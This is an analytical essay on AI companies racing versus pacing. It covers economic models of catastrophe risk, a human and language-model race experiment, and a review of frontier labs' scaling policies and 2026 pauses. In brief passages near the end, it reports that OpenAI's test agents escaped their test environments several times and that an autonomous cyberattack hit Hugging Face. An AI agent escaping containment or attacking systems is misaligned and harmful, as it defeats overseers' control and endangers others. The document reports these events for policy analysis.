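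A rule that bound only American companies probably could not last 69 months. The AI Futures Project estimates that Chinese developers would catch up in about a year if American development halted. If the delay can last at most a year, the best common rule leaves a 47% probability of catastrophe and achieves only about 40% of the reduction possible with unlimited time. One company slowing down alone would achieve about a quarter of that reduction, because its rivals would slow only part of the way.

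More safety research helps less in a race than it would under a common rule. If every company put 25% of its computing power into safety, the probability of catastrophe under a common rule would fall from 5.8% to 4.1%. Three rivals would respond to the safer conditions by putting all their remaining computing power into capability research, and the probability would fall only to 53.6%. If safety research became 25% more productive, the probability would fall from 75% to 63% at an unchanged speed, but rivals would speed up, so it would fall only to 66%.

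The model is also relevant to the dispute about the number of companies. With two rivals, the period lasts about 28 months and the probability of catastrophe is 53%. With four, each company puts as much into capability research as the model allows, the period shrinks to under 15 months, and the probability rises to 81%. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues divided a fixed pool of resources among more firms, while Gan gave each new company its own computing power, so the two results support each other but come from slightly different tests. Gan's calculation also assumes that each company poses less danger as the number of companies grows. If each company instead adds a fixed amount of danger, having more companies can make each one slow down, but the total danger still rises in every case from one company to five.

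In the same model, companies would slow to the pace they would choose together if they published every capability finding immediately. Also in this model, the safety accord that six companies signed at the White House in September would not change their speed.

### How much of the gap comes from the prize?

Rivalry raises the probability of catastrophe from 5.8% to 75%. The share of that increase due to the contest for the prize depends on which force Gan removes first.

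Removing the contest lowers the probability from 75% to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap and leaves little for shared risk to explain. But if the companies first count all the losses, the probability falls to 33%, and removing the contest afterward closes only the remaining 39% of the gap. On average across the two orders, removing the contest closes 65% of the gap.

The order matters because the two forces multiply each other. A rival's threshold for accepting a month of delay is 2.75% times three, or 8.25%. Without the prize, it is 0.25% times three, or 0.75%. With the prize but counting all the losses, it is 2.75% times one, or 2.75%. Whichever change comes first therefore accounts for most of the reduction. Averaging over the two orders is a reasonable way to divide the credit, but neither force has a true share that better data could reveal.

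The effect of each change alone may matter more for policy. Taking away the reward for speed would remove 63 of the 69 percentage points, while making each company count its rivals' losses would remove 42. Either one would help a great deal in this scenario.

The contest matters less when AI is less dangerous. Gan repeated the calculation with a 25% probability of catastrophe at full speed. A common rule would then lower the probability to 3.8%, and the period would last about 48 months by the same formula for arrival dates. Removing the contest alone would lower the probability to about 10%. Making companies count all the losses, without removing the contest, would lower it to about 8%. The contest explains 69% of the gap between 25% and 3.8% if it is removed first and 20% if it is removed second. The average is 44%, so shared risk is slightly more important than the contest in this case.

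### Where the inputs come from

The 18 months and the 75% in the racing row are inputs to the model. Gan took both from the AI Futures Project, along with the number of companies and a judgment that regulation could reduce the 75% to about 40%. The group offered these figures "for the sake of example" and wrote that it was highly uncertain about how fast takeoff would be and how hard AI would be to make safe. The model therefore calculates what would follow if a race would take 18 months and probably end in catastrophe, but provides no evidence that either is true.

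The 40% figure matters most because it determines how much a month of safety research is worth. The AI Futures Project meant it as the result of a system in which outside assessors limit each company's risk, but Gan applied it to a simpler policy, a twelve-month pause in capability work at the start of the period. Gan wrote in a companion paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), that nobody has measured how much protection safety research provides.

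Other inputs are Gan's own assumptions. Rivals put half of their computing power into capability research. Half of the danger at full speed comes from models in use and half from building stronger ones. Three quarters of that danger falls in the second half of the capability scale. The prize is worth half of everything the companies have at stake.

The way Gan set the strength of the contest limits what we can learn from the model about why companies hurry. Gan assumed that rivals devote half their computing power to research, calculated how much of that half could be explained by impatience and shared risk, and attributed the rest to the prize. But the model leaves out the founders' beliefs and income from customers during the takeoff period, both of which are reasons to hurry even without rivals. In the model, a company that hurried for those reasons would look exactly like one chasing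 the prize.

Gan acknowledges part of this problem, noting that the assumed racing speed largely determines how much of a company's incentive to go faster comes from the contest. If some of the speed comes from demand or belief instead, a common rule that the companies chose for themselves would set a faster pace than the model implies, and the 69 months would be too long.

### When the calculation breaks down

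Gan varied the inputs one at a time. Doubling the length of a full-speed takeoff to 36 months changes little. The common rule would stretch the takeoff to 84 months, and the contest would still account for 69% of the gap on average. The weight of the prize matters more. If a lead had half as much effect on a company's chance of winning, three rivals would take about 29 months and the probability of catastrophe would be 49%.

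Some inputs make it impossible to reproduce the assumed race, in which every company puts half its computing power into capability research:

- **A takeoff shorter than about 13 months.** The same danger then falls in fewer months, so going fast saves a company more exposure. In a nine-month takeoff, a company whose rivals choose 50% would do better either to slow almost to zero or to go as fast as it can.
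- **A pause that achieves little.** If twelve months of extra safety work left the probability of catastrophe above about 49%, safety knowledge would grow too slowly for the calculation to work.
- **Danger that comes mostly from models in use.** Above a share of about 79%, delay adds too much exposure.
- **A probability of catastrophe below about 11.8% at full speed.** The companies' impatience and the losses they ignore would then push them beyond 50% without any prize.

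The calculation also works poorly when Gan makes safety research less productive and keeps the other inputs fixed. At three quarters of the assumed productivity, rivals go as fast as the model allows. At half, Gan found no equilibrium in which all three companies choose the same speed.

A failure of this kind is a failure to explain one particular speed, and it doesn't mean that companies would stop racing. When Gan kept the strength of the contest at its original value and shortened the takeoff to 9 or 12 months, the companies raced at the highest speed the model allows.

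Two of the failures fall within the range of serious forecasts. Gan cites AI Futures Project forecasts with median takeoff periods of 9 to 18 months, and the calculation fails at the short end of that range. Gan also cites surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates of the danger are between 5% and 10%. Those surveys did not ask about a takeoff at full speed, for which the estimates should be higher. But if the danger at full speed were only 10%, companies would have enough reason to race even without a prize, because each ignores the losses it could impose on the others.

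## When do rivals hold back without being forced?

In Gan's model, each company chooses a speed once and keeps to it. Real companies watch one another and can change speed at any time. This may give them a reason to hold back, because slowing down may lead a rival to slow down too, and speeding up may start a race they would rather avoid. Economists have worked out when this reason is strong enough to prevent a race, and experimenters have paid people to play a small race and recorded their choices.

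### A race with a safety threshold

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) asked when two companies that care only about profit would slow to a safe pace without government intervention. Companies in this model can slow down, pause and resume at any time, whereas in their earlier model a company that stopped could not start again.

At every moment, each company chooses a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing). Its capability is the total of its past speeds. The safety threshold is the level of capability that people know how to handle. This threshold rises at a constant speed g, less than 1, so a company that races will eventually pass it.

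There is no danger while both companies are at or below the threshold. When either is above it, both face a hazard rate (the chance of a disaster per unit of time), which may be constant or grow with the leader's distance above the threshold. A disaster permanently ends both companies' profits. If companies pause above the threshold, their existing models remain dangerous until safety catches up.

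Until a disaster happens, each company earns profit at the rate

e^(αA − βB)

where A is its own capability and B is its rival's. Because α is larger than β, both companies earn more when they advance together.

A company that follows the racing strategy goes at full speed whatever happens. The pacing strategy depends on where the companies stand:

- **Tied.** Both race up to the threshold and then move along with it at speed g. If they are a little above it, they pause until safety catches up. If they are far above it, they race.
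- **Behind.** The company races until it catches up.
- **Ahead.** The company chooses its best reply to a rival that is catching up. It may slow down at once, race on for a while before slowing down, or never slow down.

### How much danger makes restraint possible?

Suppose the hazard rate is the same everywhere above the threshold. The companies discount future profits by 20% a year, and their profits grow by 10% a year if both race (α − β = 0.1). Safety advances half as fast as the companies can advance (g = 0.5). Both companies start at the threshold, each earning 1 a year.

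If both companies pace, their profits grow by 5% a year and there is no risk of disaster. At a discount rate of 0.2, each company is then worth 1/(0.2 − 0.05) = 6.67. If both race, their profits grow by 10% a year, but each company earns a given year's profit only if no disaster has happened yet. The hazard rate therefore adds to the discount rate, and each company is worth 1/(0.1 + hazard). The two values are equal when the hazard rate is 0.05 a year.

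Below that point, racing together is worth more than pacing together. Fudenberg and Koh show that pacing cannot last there, because either company could race ahead and be sure of earning at least as much as in a joint race. Above that point, both companies would rather pace. The general formula for the point is (1 − g)(α − β).

Passing this boundary makes pacing possible but does not rule out racing. Suppose a company is ahead of its rival, exactly at the threshold, and expects the rival to race no matter what. If it paces for a year, it avoids a year of danger but loses half a unit of capability, which reduces its later profits in proportion to α. It would recover part of that loss if the rival paced too, because it would face a weaker competitor, but it recovers nothing by pacing alone. It will therefore pace alone only if the hazard is above (1 − g)α.

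That second boundary depends on α itself. With α = 0.3 and β = 0.2, it is 15% a year.

| Hazard rate above the threshold | Value if both pace | Value if both race | Strategies that are equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% a year | 6.67 | 8.33 | Racing only |
| 10% a year | 6.67 | 5.00 | Racing and pacing |
| 20% a year | 6.67 | 3.33 | Pacing only |

At 10% a year, each company would be worth a third more if both paced. But if each expects the other to race, both race, and the chance of a disaster within ten years is 63%. The outcome depends on what the companies expect of each other, as in the version of the two-company example where both going slow and both racing were equilibria.

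The range in which companies can get stuck like this is (1 − g)β wide, so it grows with the harm each company's progress does to the other's profits. If α were 0.12 and β were 0.02, the lower boundary would still be 5%, but the upper one would fall from 15% to 6%, so companies that hardly competed would rarely race against their own interest.

Public appeals could help companies expect restraint from one another if they believe the danger is in the middle range. In September, Amodei called for pacing, and Altman, Hassabis and Musk soon supported the call. Such appeals change nothing if the companies believe the danger is below that range, because each would still earn more by racing.

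The boundaries are also a poor guide to what the public should accept, because the companies in the model lose only their profits in a disaster. At the lower boundary of 5% a year, they are indifferent between pacing safely and racing with a 39% chance of disaster within ten years. Fudenberg and Koh note that companies that cared about the wider losses would find pacing easier to sustain.

### Waiting too long

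Pacing becomes harder once the companies are well above the threshold. In the example with a 10% hazard, two evenly matched companies would pause if safety needed less than about 2.3 years to catch up. They would earn a constant profit during the pause and still face the danger. If safety needed longer, they would gain more by racing on. Companies that postpone restraint until the danger is obvious may therefore find that racing has become worth more to them than waiting.

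A leader that slows down must also let its rival catch up, because the follower races until the two are level. Joint pacing begins with this catch-up, though an outsider could mistake it for a failure of restraint. In Fudenberg and Koh's numerical example, the leader accepts losing its lead if it expects the rival to pace afterward. If the rival is going to race forever, the leader races too, because pacing until the rival catches up would leave it about 1.5% worse off than racing from the start.

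Faster progress in safety makes pacing easier. If g were 0.8 instead of 0.5, the boundaries in the example would fall from 5% and 15% to 2% and 6%, because companies that kept to the threshold would give up less growth. In Gan's model, by contrast, rivals respond to better safety research by speeding up. The results differ because safety research in Gan's model makes each level of capability less dangerous, while in Fudenberg and Koh's it raises the level that companies can reach without any danger. Racing can still be an equilibrium in Fudenberg and Koh's model when safety advances almost as fast as the companies can, if the hazard grows steadily with distance above the threshold.

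Companies may also cooperate in ways that benefit them but endanger everyone else. Fudenberg and Koh found that, in part of the middle range, two companies could both earn more by taking turns at risky development than by pacing.

### Hidden progress

The analysis so far assumes that each company sees the other's progress immediately, but real companies work on models for some time before releasing them. Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed lag during which a new model is invisible to the rival and brings neither profit nor danger. A company can then break an agreement to pace and race for the length of the lag before the rival notices. By the time the rival responds, the company has a lead it can keep.

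With the numbers above and a hazard of 10% a year, their formula implies that the companies can sustain pacing if the lag is no longer than about four years. At 6% a year, the limit falls to about eight months. Secrecy therefore threatens pacing most when pacing is only slightly better for the companies than racing. Above the upper boundary, the companies can sustain pacing however long the lag, but with any lag, both racing is also an equilibrium. Outside evaluators who could see unreleased models would shorten the lag.

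All these results assume that the companies agree on how dangerous AI is and where the threshold lies. In the example, a company that estimated the hazard at 2% would race, and a rival that estimated it at 10% would gain little by holding back alone. A shared measurement of the danger might therefore help as much as being able to see each other's work. The model also includes only two companies, and a third that refused to hold back could determine how much danger they all face.

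In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, the size of the catastrophe does not deter rivals, because it appears in every rival's payoff and cancels out of the decision about when to deploy. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the size of the danger does matter, because restraint can reduce the danger. A leader's restraint reduces it directly, and a company that is level with its rival can prompt the rival to hold back as well.

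### If one company slows down first

A company could also try to break the deadlock by committing to caution before its rivals promise anything. The University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues in which competitors should respond to a convincing commitment by slowing down, which can leave every company better off. The researchers claim a benefit from such commitments only in some environments.

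Gan calculated how large the response might be, starting from the race in which three companies each put half their computing power into capability research and the probability of catastrophe is 75%. One company then permanently cuts its share.

| Share kept by the company that slows | Rivals' share | Catastrophe if one company slows | Catastrophe if all three do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |
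| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |

Most of the benefit comes from the company's own restraint. If it cut its share to 0.06% and its rivals did not respond, the probability of catastrophe would fall to 61%. Their response lowers it by only about four more percentage points. By the same formulas, though, the company's chance of winning the prize falls from a third to about 1%.

If one company slows down slightly, its rivals may even speed up. The slowdown improves each rival's chance of winning, which gives it more to lose in a disaster and makes it more cautious. But with one competitor weakened, speeding up further can also improve a rival's odds more than before. Caution is the stronger effect if the prize is a large enough share of everything the companies have at stake. With three companies, that share must be more than half. Gan's baseline assumes exactly half, so a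 very small slowdown by one company produces almost no response. With five companies, the share must be more than three quarters. With only two, the rival always slows a little.

The two models differ more on the size and cause of the response than on its direction. In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, when a company slows down, it moves resources into safety. Its rivals become more likely to build AGI first, which probably gives them more reason to make their own work safe. In Gan's model, the safety share is fixed, and computing power taken out of capability research goes to the company's customers. Each company's work also adds to the danger whether or not that company wins. Restraint therefore changes rivals' behavior only through the contest for the prize.

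Gan also concludes that a voluntary pledge to go slowly would not hold, because each company would gain by speeding up again. Fudenberg and Koh find that such a pledge can hold in the middle range, because the companies in their model can punish a broken promise by racing. Companies in Gan's model cannot do this because they have already fixed their speeds. Frontier companies can respond to one another, so Fudenberg and Koh's model fits them better on this point. But the threat of racing deters a company only if its rivals would notice the broken promise soon enough and would not have raced anyway.

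### People in a race for money

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment on how people behave in such a race. Participants recruited online played in pairs, each as a company developing a technology, and 340 people completed the task.

In every round, each player chose Safe or Unsafe without knowing the other's choice. Safe moved a player forward one step, and Unsafe one and a half. Both players then saw the choices, earnings and progress so far. Each race lasted at least five rounds and had a 20% chance of ending after the fifth round and each later one, so the expected length was nine rounds.

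The table shows what each player earned in a round, with the player's own earnings first.

| | Rival chooses Safe | Rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Player chooses Safe | 1 and 1 | 0.6 and 2.4 |
| Player chooses Unsafe | 2.4 and 0.6 | 2 and 2 |

The player with the most steps at the end received a prize of 100, worth £2, and tied players split it. A player who won or tied, but not one who lost, could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

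These rules reward a small lead very strongly. Suppose a nine-round race has a maximum risk of 90% and the rival always chooses Safe. A player who also always chooses Safe earns 59. A player who chooses Unsafe just once wins the whole prize with a 10% chance of a setback, and earns about 99 on average.

Participants chose Unsafe in 64% of decisions when the maximum risk was 10%, and in 56% when it was either 60% or 90%. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, but found no difference. Before the race, participants also chose among gambles to measure how much risk each would accept, and this measure did not predict Unsafe choices.

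The group with a maximum risk of 10% chose Unsafe more often than the other two, by about a third of a standard deviation. But the researchers added that group later, and 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% in the group with a maximum risk of 60%. In the analysis that accounted for nationality and other differences, the effect of the risk level was no longer statistically significant.

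### Does falling behind make people take risks?

The study's title comes from unplanned analyses. When both players had just chosen Safe, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe next rose by a factor of about 1.34 for each step the player was behind. A player with an even chance of choosing Unsafe when level would therefore choose it about 57% of the time when one step behind. The estimate was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant (p = 0.11) when the analysis left out each player's first-round choice. After players had chosen Unsafe, the pattern disappeared or slightly reversed.

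The rival's last choice was a stronger predictor. In a simpler version of the analysis, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.3 times as high after the rival had chosen Unsafe as after the rival had chosen Safe. This looks like the kind of response that companies in Fudenberg and Koh's model use to sustain pacing, since a player who expects to be imitated has a reason to start with Safe. Imitation can also keep a race going once someone has chosen Unsafe.

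Some of this pattern may arise because certain pairs took more risks throughout. When the researchers accounted for each pair's general level of risk-taking, the increase in the odds shrank to a factor of about 1.3 and narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.057).

The word "drives" in the title is therefore too strong. The experiment didn't randomly assign players to fall behind, and choosing Unsafe moves a player ahead, so players who choose it often tend to be in front. This could hide part of a real effect of falling behind. A better test would give randomly chosen players a head start. The data fit the idea that people take more risks when they are losing, but they more strongly support the idea that people copy their rival's last choice.

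The experiment cannot measure how much rivalry adds to risk-taking, because every participant had a rival. A comparison group of participants working alone toward a fixed target would have shown this.

### Language models in the same game

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play the game. They collected 60 sets of choices from each model and compared them with the human participants' choices over the first five rounds.

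| Player | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 73% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 83% |

The seventh model, Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite, fell between the other two Gemini models. People varied widely in how they played, while most models kept to a few patterns, so a model could come close to the human average without playing like a person. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was low and almost never when it was high. That is closer to the prediction of a theoretical model of the game than to what people did. In the theoretical model, Unsafe play falls from 99% to 2% as the maximum risk rises from 10% to 90%.

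Small changes in the models' instructions affected their choices far more than human players' attitudes to risk affected theirs. Five of the seven models also played the game with an added sentence describing the company's executive as more or less willing to take risks. Moving from the most cautious description to the boldest raised these models' share of Unsafe choices by between 50 and 98 percentage points, which suggests that their choices largely reflected the character they had been given.

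It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but correctly updated the state of the race only 22% of the time and calculated expected earnings correctly 17% of the time. They did not report the same test for the seven models in the comparison, so those models' choices could reflect strategy, confusion or the wording of the instructions.

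In races with three, four and five players, the models did not take steadily more risks as the number of players grew. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano 84%, 87% and 84%. These results are weak evidence about whether a race among more companies is more dangerous, because the researchers also had to change the payoffs when they added players.

### From players to companies

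An experiment like this can test the mathematical models' assumptions about behavior. The companies in Gan's model respond precisely to a change in danger, but the human players behaved no differently when their maximum risk rose from 60% to 90%. If executives were equally insensitive to risk, their restraint would depend less on their estimates of the danger and more on whether they saw a rival hold back.

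But the players' situation differed from a frontier company's in ways that could make companies either more or less careful than the players were. A setback hurt only the player who suffered it, and players who always chose Safe were in no danger. Frontier companies face a shared risk that their own caution cannot remove, so they have less reason to be careful than the players did. On the other hand, the players were anonymous, would never meet again, and could not talk, make promises or let anyone inspect their work. Companies can do all three, and their staff and customers may remember a broken promise for years.

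The stakes were also tiny, with a maximum bonus of £5 for the whole session. People who gamble freely with £2 may be more careful with a company, or may feel more pressure to win. A more informative experiment would let one player's Unsafe choices destroy everybody's earnings, and would hide progress in some pairs but not others. If Fudenberg and Koh are right about secrecy, players who can see their rival's progress should race less.

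## Have companies slowed down when they said they would?

Since 2023, frontier companies have promised to slow down or stop under various conditions, and in the summer of 2026 OpenAI stopped some of its training. Outsiders can check only part of this record, because "slowing down" can mean several things and the companies keep most of the evidence private.

### What would count as slowing down?

| Sign of slowing | What outsiders can see | Why it can mislead |
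|---|---|---|
| The company stops training | Usually only its own announcement | It may stop one kind of training and continue others |
| It releases a model late | The release date, but seldom the date it had planned | It can go on training and using models in private |
| It spends less computing power on capability research | Occasional figures from the company | It can relabel the work |
| Its models improve more slowly | Scores on public tests | Scores leave out private models and are too noisy to reveal a short pause |

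Private models can be far ahead of public ones, and release dates don't reveal them. In December 2026, Kaplan published charts showing how Anthropic's models had improved since 2023. The charts include three unreleased models, from August, September and November (机器之心, *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, 2026). The November model scored well above Claude Fable 5.2, the best model Anthropic had released.

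Holding back a release keeps a dangerous model away from people who might misuse it, but it does not prevent accidents inside the company, such as when OpenAI's agents escaped from a test in July.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three measurements that would help outsiders see how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how a company divides its computing power. Anthropic published its own figures in September and said it would expect them to change if companies coordinated on pacing. This implies that it was not yet working as it would under an agreement.

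### From a general pause to conditional promises

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks, published an open letter asking every AI company to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best, for at least six months. No leading company stopped. Three years later, the institute's founder, Max Tegmark, blamed the companies for the race, arguing that they had stalled regulation when they could have pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law (Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*).

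Those voluntary commitments were narrower than the letter's demand. In September 2023 Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy, promising not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm unless it had adequate safeguards. A company with such a policy stops only if its models become dangerously capable before its safeguards are ready, rather than on a set date. According to Anthropic (2026), OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within a few months.

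Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), in the version in force from May 2025, set one of its thresholds at models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make biological or chemical weapons. If Anthropic had such a model but could not yet protect it properly, it would first use temporary measures that gave the same level of assurance. If that was impossible, it would withdraw the model from customers or delete it. It would also pause the training of any model at least as capable until its security met the standard. Anthropic expected to need these stronger steps rarely, since temporary measures would usually be available.

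Anthropic never reported having to stop training under this policy. It introduced the stricter safeguards in May 2025, and in its review of the policy's first two and a half years, it credited the policy with speeding up that work. So the promise probably led the company to build safeguards sooner, but not to wait before going ahead.

Anthropic also revised the requirements as its models improved. In October 2024 it lengthened the interval between full safety assessments from three months to six, saying the shorter interval left too little time for thorough testing. In May 2025, the same month it introduced the stricter safeguards, it decided that these did not have to protect against sophisticated insiders stealing a model. It argued that the danger at that stage came mostly from users getting around a model's restrictions, and that few employees would be able to steal one. Anthropic gave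 a reason for each change, but a company that sets its own threshold for pausing can always avoid a pause by changing the threshold.

### Clauses about rivals

OpenAI's new framework, published in April 2025, added a clause about its rivals. If another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI wrote, "we may adjust our requirements." It said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, then announce the adjustment publicly, check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and still keep its safeguards "at a level more protective," presumably than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported that critics of the framework singled out this clause.

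Anthropic had a similar clause in a footnote to its 2025 policy. Under that clause, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another company passed a dangerous threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, because Anthropic's models would then add little to the total risk. If it did, it would have to acknowledge how high the total risk was and press the US government to act.

This argument makes some sense for misuse, because a safeguard on one model protects nobody if people can misuse an equally capable model that lacks it. It works less well for accidents, because a second company with poor containment adds a second source of danger. If every company had such a clause, the least careful one would determine how far the others could relax their safeguards. OpenAI's promise to announce any adjustment would at least let the public see this happening.

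### Anthropic gives up its promise to stop alone

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* and dropped the commitment to keep the risk from its own models acceptably low whatever its rivals did. In the current text (2026), the company argues that if it paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and it would lose its ability to do safety research. According to PC Gamer, Kaplan told Time that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead."

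Anthropic also gave reasons that had less to do with rivals. It said its tests could not establish whether a model had crossed a threshold, which made it difficult to persuade anyone else to act. It also said the federal government had shown little interest in safety rules, and that no single company could put in place some of the protections it expected to need. It cited a judgment by RAND, a research organization, that security against the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible."

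The new policy still contains promises to delay, but they depend on what competitors are doing.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has a clear lead | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| Every competitor at the same level can make a strong safety case | To be at least as safe as they are, and to delay if necessary |
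| A competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could match at no greater cost | To try hard to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
| A close competitor has weak safeguards | Nothing specific, though it would "strongly consider" pausing |

The second promise resembles the pacing strategy in Fudenberg and Koh's model, in which a company slows down as long as its rival does. But the promise binds Anthropic only if it has strong evidence about every relevant competitor, so one careless or secretive competitor is enough to release it. When most people in the industry talk about a race, they describe the last situation in the table.

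The promises in the first two rows apply only to models that Anthropic considers "highly capable." A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if there are signs that automated research has doubled the pace of progress and will speed it up further. In 2025, the lower of Anthropic's two thresholds for AI research was a model that could do the job of one entry-level researcher. In July 2026, Anthropic clarified that steady progress would not meet the new threshold, even if progress would have been much slower without AI's help.

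Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, wrote that the revised policy abandoned many commitments, including one not to go ahead when doing so would be dangerous. Tegmark told Axios that all the companies "succumb to the incentives," and that Anthropic was the most striking case because it had talked most about safety. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research institute GovAI, reports a justification for the change. The old policy gave Anthropic a strong reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because it would then have had to stop. Without that requirement, Anthropic may be more honest about the risk.

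The 2025 footnote shows that Anthropic had never promised to keep its safeguards regardless of what other companies did, so the revision was less of a reversal than its critics suggested. But the footnote applied only once another company was at or near a dangerous threshold without protections. In the new policy, Anthropic acknowledged that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen," but said it was likely enough to prepare for. Anthropic, the first company to make such a promise, therefore gave it up before any rival had forced it to choose, because it expected the promise to become too hard to keep. This is good evidence that competition weakens such promises.

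### OpenAI stops some training

Five months later OpenAI, which had never been known as the more cautious of the two, stopped some of its work without waiting for other companies to do the same. Shortly after the July letter, Altman said the attack on Hugging Face had forced OpenAI to pause training, Axios reported.

On August 7 OpenAI announced further restrictions, on work with an unreleased model called Astra. After testing, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached "Critical," the highest level of cyber risk in its safety framework, which covers models that can break into many well-defended systems without human help. Constantin (2026) wrote in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* that OpenAI was isolating its test environments, monitoring every run in which the model acted on its own, and halting any Astra work that lacked these controls, while work that had them could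 continue.

On August 18, OpenAI said it had "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling" so its monitoring, alignment work and security could catch up. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) reported that the pause covered only some training. Altman wrote that the whole field would have to agree on safety standards, but that OpenAI would "act unilaterally in the meantime."

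OpenAI's slowdown is hard to reconcile with the idea, which the company had endorsed in the July letter, that competitive pressure keeps any one company from slowing down alone. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave two reasons for the slowdown, the Hugging Face attack and the early test results for Astra, and neither depended on what its rivals were doing.

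Constantin asked whether the restrictions had come too late. OpenAI's test agents had escaped at least three times in three weeks, although the company had deliberately lowered the agents' safeguards for the tests. A company that has just lost control of its agents also has ordinary reasons to stop, including lawsuits and the risk of a worse incident. Still, the August 7 measures followed rules OpenAI had written in advance, so in this case a safety policy did restrict a company's work.

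The restrictions did not hold Astra back for long. OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 27 days after it announced the restrictions and 16 days after its statement about slowing down. Three days after the release, Pachocki wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. Two days later, OpenAI disclosed that it had an unreleased model more powerful than Astra, Axios reported.

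None of this proves that OpenAI had resumed the training it stopped. It could have finished both models before the pause, and it may have kept some restrictions in place after the release. But the public can't tell how much training OpenAI stopped, for how long, or how much the pause delayed Astra.

### The quiet weeks of August

For a few weeks that month, frontier AI development seemed to slow down. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared it to a motor race under a caution flag, when nobody may overtake, though the companies had no formal agreement. OpenAI and Anthropic had both held models back. In April, for example, Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos but withheld it because of its ability to find security flaws.

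Siegler thought the companies might be afraid of what they were seeing in their newest models, but also listed less flattering explanations. They might want to control their spending before selling shares or make it harder for newcomers to follow them, or they might have run out of computing power. The White House was also planning to vet frontier models before their release, which could have delayed launches whatever the companies wanted.

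Anthropic's December charts show one new internal model in August and another in September, so the company was still producing models during the quiet weeks. This is hard to reconcile with a general slowdown in research, or with a shortage of computing power severe enough to stop it. It fits better with explanations that concern only releases, such as caution about giving the public access to a model or the expectation of government vetting. Not every company was quiet during those weeks, as SpaceXAI launched Grok 4.6.

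A company watching its rivals in August could easily have concluded, wrongly, that they were slowing their research. If it had slowed its own in response, it would have fallen behind.

### Anthropic's steps since September

Anthropic has kept the specific promise it made in September, when Amodei said it would work with embedded evaluators. That work had begun by November. Anthropic also published measurements of its own pace, and in December Kaplan released the kind of figures that companies usually keep secret. In his second essay, Amodei described several voluntary actions as first steps toward the rules he wanted Congress to pass, and said he hoped to formalize these actions over time.

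Anthropic continued to release models, with Claude Sonnet 5.5 on September 28, Claude Haiku 5.5 nine days later, and Claude Fable 5.2 in November. These launches broke no commitment, because Amodei had not promised to slow down alone. But the voluntary steps seem to have given outsiders a better view of Anthropic's work without noticeably slowing it.

Amodei wrote that Anthropic had repeatedly given up revenue or a large part of its lead for its mission. He also conceded that being ahead speeds up the whole field, and said the company would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely. No test result or date would trigger that stop, so it depends entirely on what Anthropic's leaders believe. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, judged that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage, sometimes does not, and at other times is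 left little choice by circumstances.

METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic and published its findings in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Competition can therefore keep the public from checking whether a company has slowed down, even when the company has given an outside evaluator access.

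### Did progress slow down in 2026?

If the pauses had been large, the models' measured progress should have flattened. One measure is pretraining loss, a text-prediction score from the first stage of training, where lower is better. Pachocki, who wanted to use this score for common limits, published it in November for 13 OpenAI models going back to GPT-3.5, measured on the company's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since February 2026, roughly seven times as fast.

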